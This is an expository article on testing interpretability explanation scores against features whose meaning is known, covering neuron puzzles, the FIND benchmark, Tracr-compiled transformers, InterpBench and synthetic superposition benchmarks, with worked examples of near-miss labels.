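# Validating Explanation Scores on Features Whose Meaning Is Known

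## What an explanation score measures and how known features test it

Automated interpretability methods use language models to describe in words what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. One model reads passages that strongly activate some part of the network and writes a label, a short text describing which inputs activate that part. (Papers also call the label an explanation or a description.) A second procedure then gives the label an explanation score, which measures how well a reader who has only the label can predict where the part is active. Researchers use these scores to discard bad labels, compare methods, and estimate how much of a network people can understand.

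An explanation score is a measurement, and it can be wrong. To test it, researchers take a part of a network whose meaning they already know, give the scoring procedure a correct label and a subtly wrong one, and check whether the correct label gets the higher score.

### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

A feature is any single number that a network computes from its input. The simplest example is a neuron, a unit in one of the network's hidden layers. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron takes one value, its activation, at every token.

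Neurons looked like poor material for labels, because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that re-expresses a layer's activations in terms of a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write it as

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e)_i, \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

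Here $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector at token $x$, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of the $i$-th feature, or latent. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves most latents inactive. Each latent has a fixed direction $d_i$, and the sum of the active directions, weighted by their latents' activations, approximately reconstructs the original vector. $W$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and the directions are learned in training, and the number of latents $m$ is far larger than the number of entries in $\phi(x)$.

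In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied autoencoders with up to 131,000 latents per layer, fewer than 60 of which were active at a time. Individual latents are therefore rarely active. A feature's activation frequency is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. When they ran 10 million tokens of web text through their largest autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, about 30% of the latents activated at most 200 times, a frequency of 0.002% or less, and 15% never activated.

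### How a language model writes a label

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model could do the labelling by having GPT-4 write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues adapted the idea to sparse autoencoders. For each latent, they show Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the latent is active somewhere. The prompt highlights the activating tokens and lists their activation strengths, and the model briefly describes what the snippets have in common. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million latents this way costs $200. That is far more labels than anyone will read, so the checking has to be automatic too.

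The choice of snippets affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that a model given only the snippets with the strongest activations tends to write a concise, specific label that fits those snippets but misses the rest of the distribution. When the snippets are drawn equally from every tenth of the activation range, the label can be too broad to mean much. The ordinary pipeline therefore routinely produces labels that are slightly too narrow or slightly too broad, and a useful score has to detect both errors.

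### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Every scoring procedure needs a judge, a model or person who reads the label and predicts where the feature is active. The scorer consists of the judge, the test inputs and the formula that compares the predictions with the feature's actual activations.

In the simulation method of Bills and colleagues, the judge reads a passage and uses the label to predict how strongly the feature activates at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Because a full simulation takes a lot of compute, the judge usually sees a mix of the passages that activate the feature most and passages drawn at random, which is called top-and-random sampling. Paulo and colleagues concede that this biases the score and describe it as a way to reduce variance with little compute. Most GPT-2 neurons had low simulation scores. OpenAI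 reported just over 1,000 labels that scored 0.8 or more, about a third of one percent of the total.

Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no prediction is nearly as informative as a graded one. A sparse latent is zero almost everywhere, so a predictor that outputs the latent's average nonzero value when it predicts activity, and zero otherwise, could explain most of the variance. They therefore propose two tasks that require less compute.

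In detection, the judge gets a label and a handful of passages and picks out the passages that contain what the label describes. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each passage are already marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones the label describes. A label that names the right tokens but misses the required context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend running both.

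They illustrate the tasks with a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the detection example, the judge should pick a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in Tolkien. In the fuzzing example, a passage with "running backs" and "end" (as in defensive end) marked also counts as correct. This is reasonable because the label is loosely worded, but it leaves unclear whether the latent is about tight ends or about football positions in general. The detection example cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a judge would tell the two sentences apart equally well with either label.

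### Notation and formulas

An explanation score is a function $s(a, c)$ of two vectors over $N$ inputs, which may be tokens or whole passages. The vector $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ holds the feature's activation on each input, and $c = (c_1, \dots, c_N)$ holds a 1 where the label's concept is present and a 0 elsewhere. For most labels, the true $c$ is unknown and the scorer uses the judge's estimate of it, so a bad score can come from the formula $s$ or from errors in the judge's estimate.

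Most of the common formulas also need $a$ to be binary, so the feature counts as active when $a_i$ exceeds some threshold. This gives four counts of inputs: true positives (TP), where the concept is present and the feature is active; false positives (FP), where the concept is present but the feature is inactive; false negatives (FN), where the concept is absent but the feature is active; and true negatives (TN), where the concept is absent and the feature is inactive.

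In a hypothetical set of 10,000 passages, an on-off feature is active on exactly the 10 that mention a tight end. The label "football positions" fits those 10 and another 40, which gives TP = 10, FP = 40, FN = 0 and TN = 9,950. The last column of the table gives this label's score under each formula. The correct label, "tight ends", would score 1 under every formula.

| Formula | In words | Definition | "Football positions" |
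|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the inputs where the concept is present, the share on which the feature is active | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | 0.20 |
| Recall | Of the inputs on which the feature is active, the share where the concept is present | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | 1.00 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ | 0.33 |
| IoU (intersection over union) | Inputs with both, divided by inputs with at least one | $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$ | 0.20 |
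| Balanced accuracy | Average of the hit rate on active inputs and the hit rate on inactive ones | $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$ | 0.998 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely $a$ and $c$ rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | $\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}$ | 0.45 |

The bars in the last row denote averages over the $N$ inputs. Simulation uses Pearson correlation because it is the only formula here that takes graded activations as they are. Even a perfectly correct yes-or-no label scores below 1 on graded activations, since it carries no information about strength. On the same inputs, the label "football positions" scores from 0.20 to 1.00 depending on the formula, so the formula needs testing as much as the judge does.

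### Why scores on ordinary features are hard to read

Nobody understands an ordinary feature in advance, so a low score for its label may mean either that the label is bad or that the scorer is. The judge may have misread a good label, or the test inputs may have been useless. Zhang and Wang give an example of useless inputs, using a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of all tokens. A uniform random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain no activations about nine times in ten, and such a sample can't test any label for the feature.

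A low score may also mean that the feature has no simple meaning. OpenAI suggested that some of its own low-scoring neurons might represent many concepts at once, or a concept that humans have no word for. The meaning of other features lies in what they make the model output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description covers the inputs that activate it. Its detection score was 0.6. Someone who saw only that score could not tell whether to rewrite the label, replace the judge or give up on describing the inputs.

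High scores are ambiguous too, because a label that is only roughly right can earn one. In the football case, suppose the scorer uses the 10 active passages and 10 inactive ones drawn at random. The two labels lead to different predictions only on the 40 passages that mention some other position, and there is about a 96% chance that none of those is drawn. In that case, "football positions" and "tight ends" lead to identical predictions on all 20 inputs and get the same score under any formula. A deciding input is one on which a correct label and a wrong one lead to different predictions, and random text contains few of them when the wrong label is close to the correct one.

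*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge given its neuron descriptions can predict whether a neuron will fire in a passage with 95% accuracy "vs random text". This is good evidence that the descriptions are roughly right but weak evidence that they are precise, since a slightly too broad description could score about as well. In another test, a model wrote text from the descriptions, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. A description that was too broad would probably do poorly on this test, but one that was too narrow might still do well.

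How far to trust such evidence became a public question in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have "one main job". A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

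Cammarata grants part of this. He writes that the share depends on how far down into weak activations one looks and on what one counts as "one thing". His figures for an older model, GPT-2 XL, show how much such choices can matter. According to the Hindustan Times, he could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, and he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Because the network is the same, the whole difference comes from the labels, the tools and the standard for success, but the two percentages do not show how much each contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, similarly complained that the headline move from 1.7% to 90% was never a like-for-like comparison.

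In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also counted what neurons add to the model's output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, this neuron appears to have a single function, but the automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

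### Known features and the pass condition

A known feature is one whose meaning somebody fixed in advance or established without using the explanation score. It may be a synthetic neuron, a function written to be active on exactly the inputs that fit a given description. If the correct label for such a feature scores badly, the scorer is at fault, because the feature does have a simple meaning and the label describes it. Zhang and Wang likewise say that the claim that a feature stands for one concept "can be checked directly" where the true relation between concepts and features is available, and that elsewhere the evidence depends on the explainer, the evaluator, the test data and how finely one divides concepts.

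A test on known features still needs wrong labels to compare with the correct one, and unrelated labels make the test too easy. Paulo and colleagues illustrate another of their scoring methods by comparing the tight-end label with "Sentences about dogs". Almost any scorer would score the correct label higher there, since that only requires distinguishing football from dogs. Near-miss labels, which are wrong but agree with the correct label on most inputs, cause the trouble in practice. For a tight-end feature, examples include "football positions" and "Rob Gronkowski".

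Write $c^*$ for the vector of the correct label and $c'$ for that of a near miss. The scorer passes on a known feature if

$$s(a, c^*) > s(a, c') \quad \text{for every near-miss label } c' \text{ in the test.}$$

The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a failure. If the test inputs include no deciding input, $c^*$ and $c'$ are the same vector on those inputs, and no formula can separate them. Any gap in the scores then comes from the judge reading the two wordings differently, and is as likely to favour the wrong label as the right one.

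## Synthetic functions with a known description

The most direct way to know what a feature means is to choose its meaning in advance. A researcher writes a rule, such as "active on words about road transport", and produces activations that follow it. The rule is the correct label, and for an on-off feature the label's vector $c^*$ equals the activation vector $a$. This does not require a trained network. The researcher can type the activations by hand, compute them with a program, or prompt a language model to apply the rule to each input.

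### Neuron puzzles

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) presents 19 "neuron puzzles" alongside its labels for GPT-2, and credits the idea to William Saunders and the implementation to Henk Tillman. Each puzzle consists of a true explanation, a set of sentences with an activation for every token, and a list of false explanations. The activations are handwritten rather than computed by a network, and any token without a number counts as zero.

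In puzzle 11, the true explanation is "language related to something being stopped, prevented, or halted, but only when negated", so "stop" should be active in "they won't stop" but not in "please stop". The puzzle seems to be modelled on a real case. According to the credits of the OpenAI paper, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that explanations were too broad.

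*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) uses the puzzles to compare five formats for showing activations to the model that writes the explanations. OpenAI's original format lists every token with its activation, while a simpler format called Summary gives the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. The model wrote three explanations per puzzle with each format. On puzzle 11, according to the paper's project page, GPT-4 produced "verbs related to cessation or stopping" with the original format and got none of its three attempts right. With Summary, it mentioned the negation and got all three right. Puzzle 6 is active on historically inaccurate years "and nothing else", but GPT-4 with the original format described years in historical events in general. Both wrong explanations are too broad because they omit a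 condition, and a scorer has to catch near misses like these.

Lee and colleagues then compared the formats across all 19 puzzles by measuring the cosine similarity between text embeddings of each explanation and the true one. With GPT-4, the original format averaged 0.856 and Summary 0.866, with standard errors of about 0.005. They call the puzzle results borderline significant because there are so few puzzles. The gap may also be small because an explanation that omits "only when negated" still shares a topic with the true one, so the omission barely lowers its similarity score.

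That experiment tested the models that write labels. The false explanations can also test the scorer, but 19 puzzles would give only a rough estimate of its pass rate. If the true rate were 80% and the puzzles were independent, the standard error would be about nine percentage points.

### Text modules and vision neurons

Chandan Singh and colleagues built 54 planted features for *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023). Each is a text module, meaning anything that takes in text and returns a number, with a known keyphrase and an underlying collection of texts. A language model receives 30 phrases drawn from the 50 that produce the module's highest outputs and proposes five explanations. Singh and colleagues checked the explanations with a search pattern for the right words and with BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts. They also found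 that the modules responded more strongly to phrases about their own keyphrase than to phrases about other modules' keyphrases.

Some of these modules share a keyword that is less specific than their planted meanings. For example, the modules for text in favour of environmentalism and text against it have the same keyword, so an explanation that names the topic but misses the stance matches both.

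*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), by Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues, extends the idea to images. It introduces MAIA, a vision-language model with tools for experimenting on other networks, and tests it partly on synthetic vision neurons. Each of these neurons is an open-set concept detector, a model that detects whatever a given text names, and the text serves as the neuron's true description. On both synthetic and real neurons, MAIA's descriptions predicted behaviour better than those of the baseline methods, and in many cases about as well as human labels. However, the text may not match a synthetic neuron's behaviour exactly, because the detector makes mistakes. If it misses small dogs in the background, the "dog" neuron responds only to conspicuous dogs.

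### How FIND builds its functions

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) introduced FIND (Function Interpretation and Description), the largest of these collections, as a benchmark for labelling methods. It contains 2,275 functions, each a separate Python script that a labelling method can run on inputs of its choice without seeing the code.

A thousand of the functions take numbers as input. Most are single formulas, such as a straight line, a sine wave or an absolute value, and 15% add or multiply two formulas. FIND then makes some of them harder. It adds random noise to the output of one group. Functions in another group have a corrupted subdomain, an interval on which the function returns values close to its overall mean instead of the correct ones. In a third group, a small neural network trained on 10,000 points replaces the formula.

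Noise lowers the score of a correct label, but by a predictable amount. If the rule's output $r$ has variance $\sigma_r^2$ and independent noise adds variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, any label with predictions $c$ has the expected correlation

$$\rho(c, r+\varepsilon) = \rho(c, r)\cdot\frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

The second factor is the same for every label, so noise shrinks the scores of the correct label and the near miss by the same proportion. With enough inputs, the correct label still scores higher.

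Another thousand functions take strings. About 30% perform a single operation, such as reversing the letters, and the rest chain operations. One of them advances the last letter of a word by one place in the alphabet and then reverses the result, which turns "apple" into "flppa".

The remaining 275 functions take words or names and come closest to the features of a language model. Of these, 75 look up facts. They comprise 25 plain relations, such as country to capital, and two corrupted versions of each, for example one that returns "undefined" for countries in South America. Another 140 respond to a single concept, such as road transport, chess or the Middle Ages, and 60 respond to either of two concepts, to imitate neurons that represent more than one thing.

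No short program can decide whether a word has to do with the Middle Ages, so FIND gives these rules to Vicuna-13B, a language model derived from Meta's LLaMA. The prompt tells Vicuna to return 1 if the input is related to the concept and 0 otherwise. The function's output is the probability of a 1 when only the two digits count:

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}, \qquad p_i = e^{\text{logit}_i}$$

A logit is the raw score the model assigns to a possible next token. The output ranges from 0 to 1, like a graded activation.

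### Whether Vicuna follows the rule

These concept functions are arguably not known features, because the feature is Vicuna's actual behavior and the researchers know only the instructions they gave it.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested this on the functions. People listed ten associated words for each of the 140 concepts, and the functions' mean output for these words was 0.85. Their mean output was 0.08 for ten distractors per concept, drawn from the lists for other concepts. On the factual relations, Vicuna answered correctly 91.2% of the time.

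Some of the functions are weak, which the averages don't show. The "hiking" function gives only 0.384 on its own words and the "proteins" function 0.399, so both miss much of what they should respond to. The function for "the relationship of an element to its class" gives 0.893 on its own words but also 0.708 on random ones, and it is hard to tell from its description what it does. A test of a scorer should leave such functions out.

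A function can match its description well on average and still fail on the inputs that distinguish the correct label from a near miss. Suppose the feature is either on or off, and let $D$ be the set of inputs on which the two labels disagree. Both labels make the same errors outside $D$. On each input in $D$, the feature agrees with exactly one of them, so the correct label makes fewer errors in total only if the feature matches it on more than half of $D$. Randomly drawn distractors include few inputs from $D$, so they give little information about this share.

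In a published session with GPT-4, the road-transport function returned 0.98 for "car" and "bus", 0.95 for "motorcycle", 0.13 for "train", and less than 0.002 for "airplane", "boat", "helicopter" and "submarine". The last five words distinguish "road transport" from the broader "transport", and the low scores on all five fit "road transport", the correct label. But "bicycle" got only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, "motor vehicles on roads" fits the words in the session better than the official description does, so a scorer would be right to prefer it, even though it is supposed to be a near miss.

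So the objection holds for fine distinctions, but it can be met by first running the function on inputs that test those distinctions and correcting the description if it doesn't match the function's behaviour. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) takes a similar precaution on a related problem. It generates data from a planted formula, fits a statistical model to the data, and asks a language model questions about the fitted model. The correct answers sometimes come from the formula and sometimes from running the fitted model, which may not have learned the formula exactly. FIND's string functions and plain numeric formulas avoid this difficulty because their code implements the described rule exactly.

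### The three-way choice test

FIND is mainly a test of the systems that write labels, but to grade them it needs a scorer of its own. For text labels this is a choice among three examples:

1. The labelling system experiments on the function and writes a description, for instance "maps countries to their capitals".
2. A judge receives the description together with three input-output pairs. One comes from the function itself, such as Germany and Berlin. The other two come from randomly chosen functions of the same type, such as Germany and Europe, or ruby and red.
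3. The judge picks the pair that fits the description best.
4. The test repeats this with ten different triplets per function, and the score is the share of correct picks.

For concept functions, the judge sees only inputs. Given a description of a function for Greek mythology, it might have to choose among "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU".

A useless description gives the judge no reason to prefer the true example. If the judge's choice is unrelated to which of the three examples is correct, it is right with probability 1/3, so a score of 0.33 is no better than chance. Both Llama 2 models that Schwettmann and colleagues tested scored 0.33 on string functions. In many cases, the models had made up a function's outputs without running it.

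The judge is a version of Vicuna-13B that Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. They measured its accuracy by giving it true descriptions, for which a perfect judge would score 1. It scored 0.956 on strings, 0.981 on concepts and 0.998 on relations. Its 30,000 training examples came from true descriptions of these same functions, which may explain part of its accuracy. GPT-4, without this training, scored 0.900, 0.964 and 0.952. Vicuna without fine-tuning scored between 0.345 and 0.400, close to chance, so using it as the judge would have given even accurate labels low scores.

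Human judges did about as well as the fine-tuned model. With the true descriptions, they scored 0.975 on 25 concept functions and 0.968 on 25 relations. When they judged labels written by GPT-4, their scores for individual functions had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the model's. The fine-tuned model can therefore replace human judges on this task, though people who see the same triplets have no more deciding inputs than the model does.

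### What GPT-4 achieved in 2023

Schwettmann and colleagues tried three ways of labelling. The language model either acted as an agent that chose its own inputs, wrote a label from fixed examples, or acted as an agent that started from those examples. They graded code as well as text. Numeric code succeeded if its mean squared error, divided by the mean square of the true output, was below 0.1. String code had to reproduce the true outputs exactly on ten test inputs. The table gives GPT-4's success rates.

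| Functions | What the test grades | Agent alone | Fixed examples | Agent with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code, small error | 0.33 | | |
| String | Code, exact match | 0.23 | | |
| String | Text, three-way choice | 0.82 | | |
| Concept | Text, three-way choice | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relation | Text, three-way choice | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The score on concepts rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when the models were given ten words per function to start with, two of them related to the concept. Without these, the models began with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which are uninformative about a function that responds to arachnids. The low score here reflected poor labels, which the models produced because they had never seen the function active.

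These figures are for models from 2023, and GPT-4 was the strongest of those tested. They don't show how well a 2026 model would label the same functions. Newer papers that use MAIA apply it to features without a planted answer. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with GPT-4o on neurons from two image classifiers, at a cost of $65 and $116 per hundred neurons. *AnyBottle* (2026) adapts its prompts to label visual concepts that a network has learned.

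The string results bear most directly on the scorer and are less dated than the rest of the evidence. GPT-4's text passed the three-way test at a rate of 0.82, while its code for the same functions scored only 0.23. Guessing explains some of the gap. If the judge knew the answer in a share $k$ of the triplets and guessed in the others, then $k + (1-k)/3 = 0.82$, which gives $k = 0.73$, still about three times the rate for code.

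Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the three-way test, which tolerates vague descriptions and small errors. For example, one FIND function turns "apple" into "flppa". If the label says only that the function reverses the string, the judge still picks "flppa" over "APPLE" and "bpple", the outputs of two other FIND functions, because it is the closest to a reversal. However, code that only reversed the string would return "elppa" and fail on every word.

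But GPT-4 could also have described a function correctly and then made a mistake in the code. The two rates alone don't show how many of the passing descriptions were wrong. To find out, someone would have to work out by hand what each description implies for the ten test strings and compare the results with the function's outputs, requiring the same exact match.

### Near misses in the three-way test

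Schwettmann and colleagues also tried a simpler scorer, in which GPT-4 grades how well the label agrees with the true description. GPT-4 rated "road transportation" and "transportation" as describing the same function, and "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same description with an exception for South America. They report that the three-way test is more sensitive to such differences because its designers can choose examples that isolate them.

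With random distractors, whether the test catches the error depends on which distractors are drawn. By a rough count, 8 of the other 139 single concepts in FIND concern transport, including aircraft, sailing and rail transport. If the two distractors come from two concepts picked at random from the 139, about 11% of triplets contain a word that could mislead a judge who has the label "transport". A set of ten triplets contains at least one such word about 70% of the time, so the test has a fair chance of catching the error.

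A label that is only slightly wrong is much more likely to go undetected. In the session described above, GPT-4 concluded that the road-transport function was selective for "ground transportation vehicles", which is slightly too broad, although it had seen the function return 0.13 for "train". A word from the rail-transport list would be the most obvious way to expose the error, but ten random triplets include no words from that list about 87% of the time.

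The corrupted relations show that a nearly correct label can pass. GPT-4 missed the corruption in almost all of them and wrote nearly the same labels as for the intact relations. Two of the ten triplets came from the corrupted part, so omitting it from the label could lower the score by at most a fifth. GPT-4's labels scored slightly higher on the corrupted relations than on the intact ones. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest including more examples from the corrupted part to test whether a label mentions it. This helps only someone who already knows where the label and the function differ, as one does with a planted exception.

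Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities, since it does not measure whether a method yields useful insights about real models. Its functions are also black boxes, whereas most interpretability research looks inside the network. A script for "road transport" has no neighbouring neurons that respond to similar words and no training that could have given it unexpected responses. A scorer that works on such functions may still fail on features that a network has learned.

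## Compiled transformers and toy models

A researcher can also decide what an internal number in a network should represent, then set or train the weights so that it does. Unlike a FIND script, such a feature has neighbouring features with related meanings.

### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of layer. One of them has three lines:

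```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

Tracr works out which values each variable can take. It then turns the first line into an MLP that acts as a lookup table, and the other two into an attention head. An attention head can't give a position a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the head's raw scores by a large factor, 100 by default. The selected positions then get almost equal weights and the rest almost none. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. This program needs 14 dimensions, of which 12 carry the input.

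| Dimensions | What they carry |
|---|---|
| `tokens:x`, `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c` | 1 if the current token is that letter |
| Start marker | 1 at the marker that opens every sequence |
| `indices:0`, `indices:1` and so on | 1 if the token is at that position |
| `one` | Always 1, for use as a constant |
| `is_x` | 1 if the current token is "x", computed by the first MLP |
| `frac_prevs` | The fraction of tokens so far that are "x", computed by the second attention layer |

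### A compiled feature worked out by hand

Lindner and colleagues run the network on the sequence x, a, c, x. The first token is an "x", so `frac_prevs` starts at 1. It is one out of two at "a", one out of three at "c", and two out of four at the last "x", so the activation vector is $a = (1, \frac12, \frac13, \frac12)$.

The next table compares the correct label with three wrong ones. The last two columns give each label's correlation with $a$ and its F1 when any activation above zero counts as active.

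| Label | x | a | c | x | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the fraction of tokens so far that are x" | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "the token x" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "an x has appeared" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1.00 |
| "the fraction of earlier tokens that are x" | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −0.65 | 0.86 |

The explanation "the token x" gives the right value only at the first position. Its value is too low at "a" and "c" and too high at the last "x". It also exactly describes a neighbouring dimension, `is_x`, so some near-miss explanations can come from the compiled program itself.

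The label "an x has appeared" ties with the correct label on F1, and would on any sequence, because the fraction is above zero exactly when an "x" has appeared. No score that uses only yes-or-no values at this threshold can distinguish the two labels. Correlation can distinguish them, but only on sequences where the fraction varies after the first "x".

The last label leaves out the current token, and the table counts the fraction at the first position as 0 because nothing comes before it. This is an easy mistake to make, since Lindner and colleagues themselves describe the output as the fraction of previous "x" tokens. The `<=` in the code settles the matter. Let $f_n$ be the fraction at position $n$ with the current token included, $g_n$ the fraction without it, and $x_n$ the value of `is_x`. Then for $n > 1$

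$$f_n = \frac{(n-1)\,g_n + x_n}{n}, \qquad f_n - g_n = \frac{x_n - g_n}{n}$$

The gap is at most $1/n$. The error would barely show up in a test on passages of several hundred tokens, but it produces a negative correlation in a test on four tokens.

The choice of sequences matters for the other labels too. On a, c, a, x, the feature's activations are (0, 0, 0, 1/4) and "the token x" predicts (0, 0, 0, 1). Both labels now have a correlation of exactly 1, although the wrong label's last prediction is four times too large. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives the general rule that multiplying all predictions by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the correlation unchanged. To expose the error, the sequence needs other tokens after an "x".

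Sequences without any "x" raise the scores of the wrong labels because OpenAI's code, as Chen notes, pools the tokens of all test sequences into one correlation. Suppose the test set consists of x, a, c, x and four other four-token sequences that contain no "x". All four labels correctly predict zero throughout the added sequences. The correlation rises from 0.67 to 0.82 for "the token x" and from −0.65 to 0.49 for the label that omits the current token, and "an x has appeared" now gets 0.90. The correct label still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin, and a judge that makes a few arithmetic mistakes could reverse the order.

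### Whether compiled weights are too clean

The usual objection to such tests is that no trained network looks like a compiled one. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues accept this objection and call evaluations on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

They tried to make the networks more natural by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned matrix. The program above worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the matrix discarded the inputs for "a", "b" and "c", which the calculation doesn't need, and made `is_x` and `tokens:x` share some of their space. But in a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network reached almost perfect accuracy while its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's.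 It apparently stored a token's target position as a single number, where the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. The compiler's annotations no longer described the compressed network's internals exactly, so its features were no longer fully known.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train new transformers to follow a known program, using a method called Strict Interchange Intervention Training:

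1. They assign each step of the compiled program to an attention head or an MLP in a new, larger transformer.
2. They run the new network on two inputs and replace one component's activations on the first input with its activations on the second. They make the same swap in the compiled network and train the new one to give the same output. If the first input is x, a, c, x and the second is a, a, c, x, swapping the component assigned to `is_x` should change the final output from 1/2 to 1/4.
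3. They also swap the activations of components with no assigned step, and penalise the network if its output changes. Without this penalty, those components often took over part of the computation.
4. They train the network on the task itself as well, without any swaps.

The collection has 86 such networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of these in detail. They trained those 16, and one network based on a hand-written circuit, until each passed every swap test on held-out inputs. In the network for the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the first MLP's output weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network and very differently from those of the Tracr network. Gupta and colleagues also used an automatic method to choose which components to remove from each network. Across 11 tasks, the new networks' accuracy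 after removal matched that of ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

This is a good answer for methods that search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a computation. It helps much less with explanation scores. A scorer is given text and activations but no weights, so a natural weight distribution matters only through its effect on the activations. A label also describes a single number, whereas these networks tie `is_x` to a whole MLP, so someone would still have to find the direction inside that MLP that carries the variable, and could get it wrong.

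Gupta and colleagues say that InterpBench is not suitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions. Each network performs one small task and has too few features for them to overlap. The paper also reports that setting the activations of some components outside the circuit to zero changes the output, which may mean that the known circuits are not entirely correct. The original Tracr network is therefore better for testing a scorer, despite its odd weights, because the meaning of every dimension is certain.

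### Toy models with more features than dimensions

Compiled networks leave out the crowding that makes real features hard to isolate. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. Their simplest model takes a vector $x$ of $n$ planted feature activations, compresses it to $m < n$ numbers and tries to restore it:

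$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so the directions are known once training ends. Before the bias and the ReLU are applied, the estimate of feature $i$ is its own activation times the squared length of its direction, plus interference from every other active feature. The interference from feature $j$ is the activation of $j$ times the dot product of the two directions. If five unit directions are spread evenly around a plane, each feature's estimate includes 31% of each neighbour's activation, because the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31.

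A network may not represent every feature planted in its input. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial regime in which feature directions overlap but the network still drops some features. Anyone who wants known features from a toy model should therefore check the trained $W$ first. Elhage and colleagues expect real networks to show superposition and a mix of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several, but they are much less sure that the geometry will carry over.

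### Wrong labels and wrongly recovered features

Newer benchmarks skip the network and generate the activation vectors directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, plant 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature $i$ has a fixed unit direction $d_i$, and each sample is

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

where the strength $c_i$ is zero unless the feature fires. Here $a$ is the whole activation vector and not the activations of one feature. The probabilities of firing range from 0.4 down to 0.0005. Two thirds of the features form trees, in which a child can fire only when its parent does and siblings never fire together, as with "golden retriever" under "dog". The parent of a planted feature therefore corresponds to a label that is too broad, and its child to one that is too narrow.

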